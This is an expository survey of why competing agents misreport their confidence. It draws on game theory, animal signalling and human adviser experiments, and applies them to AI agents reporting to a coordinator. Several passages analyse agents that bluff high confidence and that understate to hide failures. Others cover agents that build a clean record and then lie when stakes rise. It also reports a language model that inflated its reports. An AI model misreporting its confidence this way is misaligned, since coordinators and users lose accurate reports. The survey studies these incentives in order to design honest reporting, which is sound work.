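A coordinator that knows this rule can undo the exaggeration, because the quantity has no upper limit at which reports would pool. In the contest between two agents, reports did pool at such a limit.

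### Wanting to look well informed

A receiver can also judge agents without announcing any rule, by using everything it knows afterward. Ottaviani and Sørensen call the resulting game reputational cheap talk. The receiver infers the private estimate behind each report and compares it with the outcome. The closer the estimate is to the outcome, the more talented the agent seems.

The agent in the earlier example, with a private estimate of 70 minutes, expects the job to take 60, so it wants the receiver to think its private estimate was 60. An honest agent with an estimate of 60 would report 55, so this agent reports 55 too. As long as the receiver believes that reports are honest, concern for reputation pulls reports toward the common expectation. For confidence reports, that expectation might be the agent's usual accuracy. An agent known to be right on 70% of its tasks would then shade every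 report toward 0.7, understating its confidence on easy tasks and overstating it on hard ones.

A receiver that understands this will correct for it, which gives the agent an incentive to shade further. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that no equilibrium reveals the private estimate. They describe an equilibrium in which the agent reveals only whether its estimate was above or below the common expectation. In the example, the two reports amount to "61.3 minutes" and "38.7 minutes". Both are right on average, so a calibration check would find nothing wrong, even though agents with estimates of 51 and 90 minutes give the same report.

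The pull toward the middle depends on several conditions:

- The agent must not know its own talent. Well-informed agents have honest forecasts that vary more around the common expectation, so an agent that knows how good it is has a reason to signal this with a bold report.
- There must be shared background information. Without it, honesty is an equilibrium both here and in the large contest.
- The receiver must be free to judge as it likes afterward. If it commits to judging only the size of the error, honest reports are again the agent's best choice.

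The evidence on professional forecasters points mostly to exaggeration. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite studies finding that stock analysts' earnings forecasts tend to be too high when they are above the public expectation and too low when they are below it, which is the pattern exaggeration would produce. This fits the contest model, but also a reputation model in which analysts know their own ability. Keane and Runkle doubted the statistical significance of such biases, because unforeseen events cause many forecasters to make the same error. *Looking into Crystal Balls*, by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, reports a laboratory test of reputational cheap talk. Reports were more truthful when the state of the world was more uncertain and when evaluators assumed honesty, as the theory predicts.

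### Honesty as an investment

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, studied repeated advice from a sender whose motives the receiver doesn't know. As *Honestly Dishonest* summarizes the model, the sender is either a friend, who shares the receiver's aims, or an enemy, who has opposing aims. An enemy may tell the truth for a while to look like a friend, then use up the resulting trust by lying.

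Suppose a hostile agent can gain 1 by misleading the coordinator about a small job today, or 5 by misleading it about a large job tomorrow, and the coordinator will never trust the agent again after catching one lie. If the agent values tomorrow's gain about as much as today's, it reports truthfully on the small job and lies about the large one. A clean record on minor tasks is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will report when more is at stake.

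Lies about confidence are also hard to expose, because a single wrong answer proves little. Bénabou and Laroque extended Sobel's model to advisers who can be honestly mistaken. In their model, ill-intentioned advisers alternate between telling the truth to build a reputation and lying to exploit it.

### Well-meaning agents that understate

Both models assume that a well-meaning adviser tells the truth. In *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001), a well-meaning adviser has exactly the same aims as the decision-maker but may still lie to avoid looking biased.

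Suppose an agent's answer is equally likely to be right or wrong, and the agent has a private check that gives the correct verdict 80% of the time. Half of all agents share the coordinator's aims and report what the check found. The other half are biased and always report high confidence. The coordinator should then put the chance that the answer is right at 60% after a high report and 20% after a low one.

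After the outcome, the coordinator updates its belief that the agent is well-meaning, which started at 0.5:

| Report and outcome | Belief that the agent is well-meaning |
|---|---|
| Low report, either outcome | 1.00 |
| High report, answer right | 0.44 |
| High report, answer wrong | 0.17 |

A high report damages the agent's reputation even when the answer is right, because biased agents send high reports more often. A well-meaning agent wants the coordinator to listen to it later, so it has some reason to report low confidence in a good answer. That reason is weak in this example, because the agent would start to understate its confidence only if later decisions mattered about 12 times as much to it as the present one.

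Morris shows that if agents care strongly enough about their reputation, only babbling is left, meaning that their reports carry no information. Well-meaning agents move toward low reports, which makes a high report even worse for the sender's reputation. Biased agents then stop sending high reports too, since these would lose them more trust and persuade nobody.

In this model, concern for reputation also makes biased agents exaggerate less and may let the coordinator learn which agents are biased. Morris finds that these benefits can be larger or smaller than the loss of honest information, depending on the parameter values.

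### The Confidence Game

Arghal and colleagues built a model specifically for confidence reports, in which the user is unsure of both the agent's honesty and its ability. In each of two rounds, the user can do a task herself, which takes effort but always succeeds, or pay the agent a smaller fee to try it. If success is worth 10 to her, avoiding the effort is worth 5 and the fee is 1, she should delegate when the agent's chance of success is above 0.6.

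Each task is either easy or hard for the agent. In the numerical version used in the experiments, the agent's chance of success is 0.85 on easy tasks and 0.15 on hard ones. Tasks are easy 80% of the time for an able agent and 20% of the time for a less able one. The agent knows which kind of task it has and reports either high or low confidence. Honest agents always report truthfully. Strategic agents try to earn as much as they can in fees, which they receive even if they fail. Unless the user delegates the task, she doesn't see whether the agent would have succeeded.

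In the last round, strategic agents have no reputation left to protect, so they always report high confidence if high reports win the task. Suppose half of the agents are honest and half of the tasks are easy. Two-thirds of high reports then come from easy tasks, so the user expects a success rate of 0.617 and delegates. If only 40% of agents are honest, the expected rate falls to 0.588 and she does everything herself. She stops delegating when the honest share falls below 44%.

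### Why honest reporting is not an equilibrium

Suppose the user believes that strategic agents also report truthfully in the first round. She then takes a high report to mean that the task is easy. If the agent fails, she blames bad luck, since even easy tasks fail 15% of the time, and her opinion of the agent doesn't change. A strategic agent with a hard task can therefore report high confidence, collect the fee and lose nothing when it fails.

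A truthful low report reveals that the task was hard. Able agents get fewer hard tasks, so the report lowers the user's opinion of the agent's ability. An agent that reports a hard task honestly therefore loses the fee now and cannot improve its prospects later. The user's trust in high reports makes bluffing safe, so honest reporting cannot last.

The proof excludes last-round equilibria that are worse for both sides than another available equilibrium. Without that restriction, truthful reporting in the first round is possible only in special cases where the agent earns exactly the same from either report.

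### How much failure a reputation can survive

When a user delegates only after reports of high confidence, how much a strategic agent bluffs depends on how a failure would affect its reputation. Arghal and colleagues distinguish three regions, defined by what would happen if strategic agents always reported high confidence.

In the robust region, the user still trusts the agent after a failure, so the agent bluffs on every hard task. When able and less able agents are equally common, an agent is in this region if the user's belief in its honesty is above 0.88.

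In the fragile region, between 0.44 and 0.88, trust survives a success but not a failure. Let δ be the weight the agent puts on the current fee and 1 − δ the weight on the next one. A bluff on a hard task gains δ and fails with probability 0.85, which costs 1 − δ. The agent bluffs every time if

δ > 0.85(1 − δ)

which means δ above about 0.46. This is the threshold of short-sightedness.

In the exposed region, the agent loses the user's trust after a high report even if it succeeds. This can happen because strategic agents send high reports more often than honest ones, so a high report counts against the agent. A bluffing agent is then certain to lose the next fee, and the threshold rises to 0.5. With these numbers, the region exists only when the user is nearly sure that the agent is one of the less able agents.

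A more patient agent in the fragile region bluffs on some hard tasks but not all, because a failure would end its reputation if it always bluffed, while bluffing would not hurt its reputation if users put every failure down to bad luck, as they would if it never bluffed. It bluffs on 33% of hard tasks when the user's belief in its honesty is 0.7, and on 55% when her belief is 0.8. More trust leads to more bluffing because she blames more failures on bad luck. At a belief of 0.5, though, the rate is 65%. Her trust is already low, and a low report, which admits that a task was hard, also lowers her opinion of the agent's ability. She keeps trusting an agent after such a report only if few strategic agents send one.

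Below the threshold, a more patient agent doesn't bluff less often, because in equilibrium the user forgives its failures more often, which cancels the effect of the added patience. A longer relationship therefore doesn't bring reports steadily closer to honesty.

### Why understating needs a suspicious user

A strategic agent with an easy task has no reason to report low confidence to a user who delegates only after high reports. It would benefit from hiding an easy task only if the user valued low reports at least as much as high ones. She would have to treat low confidence as the better sign, which is difficult because honest agents always report high confidence on easy tasks.

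Suppose half of the tasks are easy, 60% of agents are honest, and all strategic agents reverse their reports. High reports come from easy tasks 60% of the time, and low reports only 40%. If the honest share falls to 40%, these percentages swap, and a low report becomes the better sign of an easy task. Under-reporting is therefore possible only if the user believes that honest agents are a minority. This threshold of one half doesn't depend on the fee, the effort or the value of success.

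Even then, the reversal is incomplete, because strategic agents report low confidence on every easy task but high confidence on only some hard ones. In one example from the paper, the user thinks only 15% of agents are honest. Strategic agents report high confidence on 30% of hard tasks, and the user delegates after five-sixths of low reports and never after a high one. This equilibrium requires agents and users to coordinate on the strange convention that low confidence is a better sign than high confidence, so it seems an unlikely explanation for ordinary modesty.

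### Understating so that nobody sees a failure

Agents can have a simpler reason to understate their confidence. If the receiver sees results only from the agents it chooses, an agent that expects to fail can protect its record by making sure it isn't chosen.

Suppose an agent gains 1 from being chosen, loses *L* in later work if it then fails, and neither gains nor loses if it is rejected. It wants to be chosen only if its chance of success is above 1 − 1/*L*. The user takes reports at face value and wants to delegate only if that chance is above 0.6. If *L* is 2, the agent wants the task whenever its chance is above 0.5, so it inflates its report when the chance is between 0.5 and 0.6. If *L* is 4, it wants the task only above 0.75, so it deflates its report when the chance is between 0.6 and 0.75. The distortion changes direction at *L* = 2.5, where the agent's threshold is also 0.6.

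Arghal and colleagues describe a 2015 model by Camara and Dupuis in which an expert's only reward is its reputation. The expert leans toward advising against action because that advice reduces what the audience learns about the expert. A better starting reputation can make the expert less credible.

In the Confidence Game, this motive discourages agents from bluffing on hard tasks, but it doesn't make them report low confidence on easy ones when the user delegates only after high reports. In the fragile region, the user forgives failures just often enough that a patient agent with a hard task is indifferent between the two reports. The agent fails less often on an easy task, so there it prefers to report high confidence. If a coordinator drops an agent after any failure, this protection is lost and cautious agents have a reason to understate their confidence.

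### What the theorems leave out

The Confidence Game has only two rounds. Arghal and colleagues argue that the second can represent all later rounds, but the theorems cover only the two-round case. The game also has only two levels of confidence, so an agent either tells the truth or misreports completely. It cannot report 0.8 when it believes 0.7, as agents do in contests.

The largest gap for multi-agent systems is that the agent has no rival. The user's only alternative is to do the task herself, which always succeeds. With several agents, a low report could hand the task to a competitor, which would then earn both the fee and the chance to build a record. That would probably make inflated reports more attractive, but the theorems do not settle the question. A language model placed in the agent's role, also without a rival, distorted its reports almost entirely upward.

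The table sets out the direction that each model predicts.

| Condition | Predicted distortion | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Agents gain only from being selected, before anyone knows the outcome | Inflation | Farrell and Rabin |
| The best Brier score wins, and the agent is probably right | Inflation toward 1 | Lichtendahl and Winkler |
| The best Brier score wins, and the agent is probably wrong | Deflation toward 0 | Lichtendahl and Winkler |
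| The agent wants to look well informed but doesn't know its own talent, and the receiver believes its reports | Deflation on easy tasks, inflation on hard ones | Ottaviani and Sørensen |
| High reports make an agent look biased, and it cares far more about later decisions | Deflation | Morris |
| The agent's reputation would survive a failure, or the agent is short-sighted | Inflation | Arghal and colleagues |
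| The user thinks honest agents are a minority and reads low reports as the better sign | Deflation on easy tasks, inflation on some hard ones | Arghal and colleagues |
| A failure costs much more than selection gains, and rejected work leaves no record | Deflation | Camara and Dupuis |
| Payment depends on the agent's own proper score, or on that score relative to the others' average | Neither | *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* |

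## Biology: what keeps animal signals honest

Animals, like competing AI agents, could gain by exaggerating. A chick gets more food if its parents think it is hungry, and a male bird gets more mates if females think he is healthy. Yet parents and females still respond to such signals, and biologists have debated why for fifty years.

Biologists call a signal honest if the receiver can work out the sender's quality from it. This is close to informative honesty, described in the first section. Quality means the hidden trait the receiver cares about, such as health, strength or hunger. In a confidence report, quality corresponds to the agent's chance of being right.

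### From handicaps to the price of cheating

In 1975, Amotz Zahavi proposed the handicap principle, which holds that a signal is reliable because it is wasteful. A peacock's train takes energy to grow and carry, and only a healthy male can spare the energy for a large one, so females can trust it as a sign of health.

Many biologists doubted this until 1990, when Alan Grafen published a model in which males of different quality choose how large a signal to grow. Honesty was stable if enlarging the signal harmed a better male's survival less than a worse male's. *The balance model of honest sexual signaling* (Fromhage and Henshaw, 2022) repeats Thomas Getty's example of two peacocks, each with 100 eyespots on its tail. The high-quality peacock should be able to add one more with less harm to its survival than the low-quality one. Grafen concluded that any trait that signals quality must be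 a handicap.

But this condition concerns the difference between two males, and it doesn't determine how large the cost is for either of them. Honesty depends on the cost of the false signals that animals avoid sending. *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language* (Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom, 2001) illustrates this with a deliberately extreme example, in which signaling up to your true quality is free and signaling above it is fatal. Every animal then signals its exact quality at no cost. The paper also proves that honest signals can be almost free under a smooth cost function, as long as the cost rises steeply enough around the honest level.

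### Bringing the two optima together

Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, turned this idea into a general method that starts from a conflict of interest. Suppose a chick would do best with 10 grams of food, but its parent would do best by giving it 8. If the chick's benefit from *z* grams is −(*z* − 10)², it gains by asking for more than 8.

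Something has to offset that gain. The method adds a second term to the chick's fitness, called a trade-off function because it can be a benefit as well as a cost. The chick's total must then peak at the amount that is best for the parent, which imposes two conditions:

- The total must be flat at 8 grams, so that the chick gains nothing by asking for slightly more or slightly less. The chick's benefit is rising there by 4 per gram, so the trade-off has to fall by 4 per gram.
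- The total must curve downward around 8 grams, so that this point is a maximum.

The simplest function that works is *D* − 4(*z* − 8), where *D* can be any number. The table shows the result when *D* is zero.

| Food requested | Benefit | Trade-off | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 g | −9 | 4 | −5 |
| 8 g | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| 9 g | −1 | −4 | −5 |
| 10 g | 0 | −8 | −8 |

The chick does best by asking for 8 grams, and it loses nothing by making this honest request. If *D* were −3, the chick would lose 3 by begging honestly. If *D* were 3, it would gain 3 from begging, apart from the food. Either change shifts all four totals equally, so the chick still asks for 8. Számadó and colleagues conclude that how much honest signalers lose by signaling has no effect on whether honesty is stable. A signal could also benefit its sender. For example, Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022), in *Condition-dependent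 trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, suggest that an animal could signal dominance by sunbathing on the highest cliff.

The slope of the penalty at the honest level is harder to get right. Kartik's quadratic penalty for lying has zero slope there, so senders still inflate their reports a little.

The trade-off must also depend on the chick's condition. For a less hungry chick, whose parent would do best to give it 6 grams, the trade-off has to offset the gain from asking for more than 6. Suppose instead that a given call harms every chick equally, perhaps by attracting predators. Each chick wants 2 grams more than its parent would choose to give, and the least hungry gets 4 grams without calling. The harm from calling then has to rise by 4 units for every gram above 4, so a chick that honestly asks for 8 grams suffers 16 units of harm. Lachmann and colleagues accept that honest signals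 harm the signaller under such conditions.

Grafen's model also assumed that the weakest animals send no signal and incur no cost, and that costs rise steadily with the size of the signal. Számadó and colleagues argue that his costly signals followed from these extra assumptions, not from the requirements of honesty. His model defines fitness as survival multiplied by mating success, which complicates the mathematics, but honest signals can still be cost-free or even beneficial.

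Field evidence also fits poorly with the handicap principle. Begging calls burden chicks much less than biologists often assumed. Even the peacock's train doesn't hinder movement, and in one study males with longer trains took off faster.

The proof shows that an honest equilibrium can last once a population reaches it, but not that evolution will lead there. The same game may also have partly dishonest equilibria.

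### The defense of costly signaling

Defenders of costly signaling can accept the proof and still argue that cost explains honesty. Biernaskie, Grafen and Perry (2014), quoted by Számadó and colleagues, argued that costly signaling theory gives the ultimate reason for honest signals. In their view, physical constraints on how a signal grows are just one way of keeping signals honest. The dispute is partly about words, because economists call any model with a cost term "costly signaling", while biologists usually use the term to mean the handicap principle.

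Fromhage and Henshaw concede that honest signals don't have to be costly, but give a reason why many should be. A male's reproductive success depends on his mating success multiplied by his survival. Suppose his mating success equals the resources he puts into his signal, and his survival equals the resources he has left. A male with 10 units does best by splitting them equally, for a fitness of 25. So does a male with 4 units, for a fitness of 4. If the second male put 3 units into his signal, he would have 1 left for survival, and his fitness would fall to 3. The larger signal shows that its owner has more resources, and neither male has wasted anything. Honesty can fail if extra investment in survival brings sharply increasing returns, because the best males may then neglect their signals.

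The two theories are hard to separate by experiment because raising the cost of a signal usually raises the cost of cheating too. For example, both can explain the result of a blue jay experiment cited in *Maynard Smith revisited* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2025), in which honesty persisted when signals were costly and disappeared when their cost was low.

The 2022 experiment by Számadó, Samu and Takács varied the two costs separately. Groups drawn from 196 students in Budapest played a game in which signalers of high or low quality wanted a resource worth 1,200 forints to them. The receiver earned money by giving it to a high-quality signaler or refusing a low-quality one. Depending on the treatment, high-quality signalers paid 100 forints to send the stronger of two signals, sent it for free, or received 100 forints for it. Changing this cost made no significant difference to honesty,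 which stayed between 57% and 60%.

The extra cost of choosing the stronger signal over the weaker one mattered much more. When low-quality signalers paid 1,500 forints extra and high-quality ones paid 200 extra, 71% of signals were honest. The figure was 56% when both types paid 1,500 extra and 49% when neither paid extra. This supports the trade-off theory, but the effect on decisions was modest. Even in the best condition, receivers made the right choice only 58% of the time.

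### Begging that overstates need

John Maynard Smith designed the Sir Philip Sidney game, a simple model of begging between relatives. It is named after an English soldier and poet who, while dying, is said to have given his water to another man. *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* (Kane and Zollman, 2015) describes a version in which a chick is either needy or healthy, and only the chick knows which. The chick can beg, which reduces its fitness, or stay silent, and its parent then decides whether to feed it.

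Suppose a fed chick has a fitness of 1, while an unfed chick has 0.2 if it is needy and 0.6 if it is healthy. Feeding the chick lowers the parent's own fitness from 1 to 0.7. Because the parent and chick are related, each also counts half of the other's fitness as its own. The parent wants to feed a needy chick, since half of the chick's gain of 0.8 is more than the 0.3 the parent loses, but not a healthy one, since half of 0.4 is less than 0.3.

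A healthy chick still wants the food because it gains 0.4 and loses only 0.15 through its parent, a net gain of 0.25. If every chick loses the same amount by begging, that loss must be at least 0.25 to keep healthy chicks silent.

Begging that is kept honest in this way may leave both chick and parent worse off than having no signal. If 60% of chicks are needy, a parent that knows nothing about its chick does best to feed it. Counting the shares from relatives, average fitness is then 1.35 for the chick and 1.20 for the parent. With honest begging, these figures fall to 1.10 and 1.165. Quanta Magazine (2013) traces this objection to a 1997 paper by Carl Bergstrom and colleagues.

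Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi had programs learn the game by trial and error. In most cases, the donor ended up giving without any signal. A coordinator may similarly not need confidence reports if its default choice is good enough.

### Equilibria that are only partly honest

Zollman, Bergstrom and Huttegger proposed another answer in 2013, an equilibrium in which some signals are true and others are false. It can be illustrated with the same chicks and parents if only 30% of chicks are needy and begging lowers a chick's fitness by 0.1. That loss is too small to keep healthy chicks silent, and a parent that knows nothing about its chick now does best not to feed it.

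If only needy chicks begged, parents would feed every chick that begged, and healthy chicks would start begging too. If all chicks begged, parents would stop feeding them, and begging would no longer be worthwhile. These pressures balance when 43% of healthy chicks beg and parents feed 40% of the chicks that beg. A healthy chick then gains nothing on average by begging, because a 40% chance of gaining 0.25 only offsets what it loses by begging. Half of the chicks that beg are needy, so a parent does equally well whether or not it feeds a begging chick.

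In this equilibrium, 50% of begging chicks are needy, compared with 30% of all chicks, and silent chicks are always healthy. But the parent gains nothing from this information, because it does no better by feeding begging chicks than by feeding none. A coordinator in the same position could find that high-confidence answers are right more often and still do no better by acting on the reports.

The equilibrium also requires the signal to have some cost. If begging costs 0.01, healthy chicks still beg 43% of the time, but parents feed only 4% of the chicks that beg. At zero cost, parents feed none of them, so begging has no effect, as in a babbling equilibrium. This kind of partly honest equilibrium can therefore keep confidence reports useful only if false high reports carry at least a small cost.

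Kane and Zollman used simulations to estimate which outcomes evolution is likely to reach. They generated 1,000 random versions of the game in which honest, costly signaling was possible and started each from 1,000 random populations. In almost half of these versions, hardly any starting populations ended in honest signaling. Partly honest signaling evolved much more often in a separate set of random games, especially when signals reduced the sender's fitness by a small but not negligible amount. It also prevailed when the same population had both a signal that reduced fitness slightly and one that reduced it a lot.

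Near the equilibrium, the model's populations circle around it instead of settling. The share of false signals rises until receivers stop responding, then falls until they start responding again. If competing agents behaved the same way, a single calibration test would show only one point in the cycle.

Even researchers working with the handicap principle did not expect signals to be perfectly honest, and *Dishonesty and the handicap principle* concludes that they almost never will be.

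### Signals that a rival can test

Some animal signals take very little effort to produce. Male sparrows with larger black bibs, typical of dominant males, are more likely to win conflicts. Growing a larger bib takes little effort, but other sparrows attack birds whose bibs exaggerate their fighting ability.

Lachmann and colleagues attribute the difference between sparrow and peacock signals to how easily receivers can check them. A peahen learns about a male's genetic quality only through the survival and fertility of her offspring, long after she has chosen him. A sparrow can test a rival's signal by moving closer or starting a fight. They predict that signals that barely reduce the signaler's fitness will be common where interests coincide or where receivers can check the claim, and that animals will otherwise use signals that reduce it substantially.

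Researchers have to make animals send false signals to test whether receivers punish them. Bachmann, Cortesi and colleagues did this in *Real‐time social selection maintains honesty of a dynamic visual signal* (2017) with the Princess of Burundi cichlid, a fish that lives in groups with a strict hierarchy. The fish has a black facial stripe that can darken or fade within seconds. The researchers first staged fights between 20 pairs of fish of similar size. Winners ended the fights with dark stripes and losers with faded ones. The stripe at the start of a fight did not predict who would win, so it seems to show a fish's current willingness to fight, not its strength.

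They then darkened the stripes of some fish, paled those of others and gave a third group a sham treatment as a control. Each fish went through two of the three treatments and faced a mirror each time. Cichlids attack their reflections as they would other fish, so the mirror gave each fish an opponent of exactly its own size. The setup also made the reflection look like the owner of a territory.

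If the stripe were a handicap, fish should have attacked pale-striped reflections most and dark-striped ones least. If fish punish false signals, they should have attacked both altered groups more than the controls. The results matched the second prediction. Fish directed 2.6 times as much aggression at reflections with darkened stripes as at controls, and 1.5 times as much at those with paled stripes. They also attacked reflections with darkened stripes sooner, but the difference in timing for paled stripes was not statistically significant.

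This is evidence that animals can punish understatement as well as overstatement, whereas in most of the models in the previous section, an agent that understated its confidence lost work at worst. But each fish was attacking its own reflection in a mirror, so the study did not show a cheat being harmed by its false signal or becoming more honest afterward. The altered stripes were also darker or paler than any in the control group, so the fish may have attacked an unfamiliar face without recognizing a false claim.

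### Paper wasps and local conventions

Paper wasps offer another test, though their signals vary between places. In the northern United States, *Polistes dominulus* females with more broken, wavy black patterns on their faces are better fighters, and rivals use the patterns to judge wasps they have not met. *Social structure, opportunistic punishment and the evolution of honest signaling* (Clark and Kimbrough, 2017) describes experiments in which researchers altered these markings to make weak wasps look strong or strong wasps look weak. Fights then revealed the mismatch between a wasp's face and its behavior, and other wasps could punish it for that mismatch.

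The same markings are much less informative elsewhere. In *Geographic Variation in the Status Signals of Polistes dominulus Paper Wasps* (2011), Tibbetts, Skaldina and colleagues note that many queens in Spain and Italy have identical yellow faces with no black spots, so other wasps cannot use the badge to rank them. They compared six populations in the United States, Italy, Hungary and Ukraine. Italian wasps had the least broken patterns, while those from Michigan, Hungary and Kherson in Ukraine had the most broken.

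Much of this variation may come from conditions during growth. Wasps with parasites had less broken facial patterns, and Italian wasps were smaller than American ones, with heads averaging 3.05 millimeters across compared with about 3.68. A plain face could therefore belong to a weak wasp in Michigan and a strong one in Tuscany. Similarly, the same confidence figure can mean different things when it comes from different language models.

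Punishment also has to be severe to eliminate false signals. Clark and Kimbrough simulated 3,000 agents in three classes of fighting strength, and 85% of the agents began by signaling falsely. Agents fought over resources, and winners took more from losers that had signaled falsely. The strongest agents, for example, took 75% of an honest loser's resources and 100% of a dishonest one's. Winners therefore gained by punishing and didn't have to sacrifice anything to enforce honesty. The most severe penalties gradually eliminated deception, but under somewhat milder ones it persisted to a degree that depended on the class structure. Liars that won their fights escaped punishment, as an overconfident AI agent does when its answer happens to be right.

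### Bluffing when little future remains

Even a usually reliable signal is sometimes false. Fromhage and Henshaw cite male sticklebacks that become more brightly colored when they are short of food, and male fruit flies that court more when they have parasites. Both make themselves look healthier than they are, probably because they may not live long and so put their resources into mating now instead of saving them for survival.

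Females may still do well to choose bright males if most of them are healthy, so this kind of bluffing could continue without making the signal useless, much as in the partly honest equilibria. Strategic agents have the same incentive to bluff in the last round of the Confidence Game, so a coordinator might put less trust in the reports of an agent it is about to replace.

### Which conditions confidence reports can meet

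In HUN-REN's *Why are some animal and human signals honest while others are deceptive*, István Zachar, one of the biologists behind the trade-off theory, suggests asking what a particular sender would lose by faking the signal, given its other options. A bare confidence report is cheap talk, so an agent would lose almost nothing by faking it. This makes the report more like a sparrow's bib than a peacock's train, and any penalty for exaggeration has to come from whoever receives it.

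A coordinator could try to make high reports harder to produce, for example by requiring a long written justification with each one. But senders tend to find easier ways to produce such signals, which can undermine them over time. Lachmann and colleagues argue that penalties imposed by receivers last longer because senders can't control them.

The animal studies suggest that signals that take little effort to produce stay honest more easily when receivers can test them quickly. A coordinator can test code quickly but may wait months to check a forecast. Even a quick result is only weak evidence of whether an agent's reported confidence is accurate, whereas a fight tests a sparrow's strength directly. If an agent reports 0.9 but its true chance of being correct is 0.6, it takes about ten scored answers, on average, before its record is 20 times more likely under 0.6 than under 0.9. If its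 true chance is 0.8, reaching the same ratio for 0.8 over 0.9 takes nearly 70.

Repeated contact also helps keep signals honest. *Cheap talk when interests conflict* presents a model in which signals that take little effort to produce can evolve between individuals with conflicting interests, as long as they meet repeatedly. A coordinator has an advantage over wasps here because it can store every report an agent has made. But that record loses much of its value if the agent can return under a new name or if an update changes how it reports.

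The hardest condition to meet is a penalty that falls mainly on cheats. Suppose selection is worth 1 point to an agent, and the coordinator selects only agents that report at least 0.9 confidence and deducts 4.5 points for each wrong answer. An agent with a 0.6 chance of being right that bluffs its way in loses 1.8 points on average, which is more than selection is worth. An honest agent with a 0.9 chance also loses 0.45 points on average, but it still gains overall from being selected.

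The trade-off theory suggests a way to remove the honest agent's expected loss. If the coordinator also pays 0.5 for each right answer, an honest agent at 0.9 breaks even on average, before counting the benefit of being selected. The agent at 0.6 still loses 1.5 on average by bluffing.

Agents closer to the cutoff are harder to deter from bluffing. Under these payments, any agent with a true chance above 0.7 gains by reporting 0.9, because it gets the whole selection benefit and expects to lose less than 1. Making both payments ten times as large would leave only agents with a true chance between 0.88 and 0.9 with a reason to bluff. Signals that take little effort to send need a steep penalty like this for small departures from the honest level.

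But steep penalties are risky when signals are imprecise. Lachmann and colleagues point out that if sparrows often misread each other's bibs, honest birds will end up in damaging fights. An agent that misjudges itself would have the same problem. With the larger payments, an agent that sincerely reports 0.9 when its true chance is 0.85 would lose 2.5 on average, more than twice what selection is worth to it. Audits, an artificial form of punishment, would also need to allow for honest mistakes.

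## Human experiments: advisers who compete to be believed

A client can punish exaggeration by trusting an adviser less after a confident mistake, or by going to a rival next time. Researchers have tested how well this works, mostly with guessing games in which they know how strong the evidence is, so they can measure how far an adviser's stated confidence departs from it.

### Selling advice in a market

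In *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* (2011), Radzevick and Moore ran experiments in which advisers tried to sell their advice. Advisers competed with other sellers in the first experiment, and each was paired with a customer in the second. They were overconfident in both, which helped them sell. Competition made them more overconfident, and the same effect appeared in a third experiment, where some advisers were better than others.

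*Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*, a 2009 New Scientist report reposted on the blog Crossing Wall Street, describes an experiment by Moore that seems to belong to this work. Volunteers earned cash for guessing people's weights from photographs. In each of eight rounds, they bought advice from one of four advisers, knowing how confident each adviser was but not what weight the adviser had chosen. Confident advisers sold more advice from the start, and the advisers gave increasingly precise answers as the game went on. Buyers began to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but their preference for confidence outweighed this.

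The escalation disappeared when buyers only had to decide whether to buy from a single adviser. Human advisers, at least, inflated their confidence more when they had rivals. The Confidence Game of Arghal and colleagues does not show how a rival would change an AI agent's reports.

### Louder when ignored

Hertz, Palminteri and colleagues studied how advisers change their reports as they gain and lose a client (*Neural computations underpinning the strategic management of influence in advice giving*, 2017). The client is looking for a coin that is in either a black urn or a white urn, and starts each round by picking one of two advisers to follow. Both advisers then see a grid of black and white squares for half a second. The share of black squares is the chance that the coin is in the black urn. Each adviser names an urn and gives a confidence level from 1 to 5, and everyone sees both answers.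 The client opens the urn that the chosen adviser named, and everyone sees whether the coin is there.

In the main experiments, 119 people played an adviser, while a program played the client and the rival. The advisers generally overstated their confidence by about two-thirds of a level, according to a model fitted to their reports. They overstated more when the client had ignored them than when the client had chosen them, though this difference was much smaller than the general overstatement. They overstated most when they had recently outperformed the rival and the client had still ignored them. The pattern was the same in a further experiment with 32 advisers and 16 human clients.

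Only the 58 people who played online could earn a bonus for being chosen often. The others received fixed pay, so people will exaggerate even when influence is all they gain. *Self-competence increases the willingness to pay for social influence* describes a later version of the game in which advisers could give up part of their pay to raise their chance of being chosen.

Chosen advisers have a reason to be careful because they have a position to lose. *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (Lukyanov and Vlasova, 2025) reaches a similar result in a model where experts need stronger evidence to recommend a risky option as their reputation grows. But about a third of the participants in the urn game reported more confidence when chosen. People who feared negative judgments from others tended to do this, although the correlation was weak (0.25).

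In *Blend in or stand out*, Zaatri, Aderka and Hertz (2022) repeated the game with 65 new advisers and again found that they inflated their confidence less when chosen. They then paired other participants with a rival who was always highly confident or always hesitant. Most advisers matched a highly confident rival, but only those with high social anxiety also lowered their confidence to match a hesitant one. If competing AI agents behaved like the less anxious majority, one exaggerating agent could raise everyone's reported confidence, and one modest agent would not bring it back down.

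*Do we advise as one likes?* (Luo, Zhang and Pan, 2025) describes an "alignment bias", in which people shift their advice toward the opinion of the person they are advising.

### Winning by contradiction

An ignored adviser can do better still by contradicting the evidence. *Strategic disinformation outperforms honesty in competition for social influence* (Kurvers, Hertz and colleagues, 2021) analyzes a client who assigns a weight to each of two advisers and follows the one with the higher weight. After each round, the client multiplies each adviser's weight by the square of the probability that adviser gave to the actual outcome, then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

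Suppose the chosen adviser has a weight of 0.8 and the ignored one 0.2, and both see evidence that black has a 60% chance of winning. If both report 60%, the weights stay the same and the ignored adviser stays ignored. Claiming to be certain of black doesn't help, because even if black wins, the client multiplies the ignored adviser's weight by 1 and the rival's by 0.36, which leaves the rival ahead by 0.288 to 0.2. If the ignored adviser instead claims to be certain of white and white wins, the client multiplies the rival's weight by only 0.16, and the ignored adviser moves ahead by 0.2 to 0.128. This lie puts the ignored adviser ahead 40% of the time, while an honest report never does in this situation.

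The client's rule does not reward honesty, because only the leading adviser gets the client. A prize for the best Brier score has the same problem. The rule would reward honesty if advisers cared about the average growth of their weight, because the logarithm of the weight would then act as a proper score.

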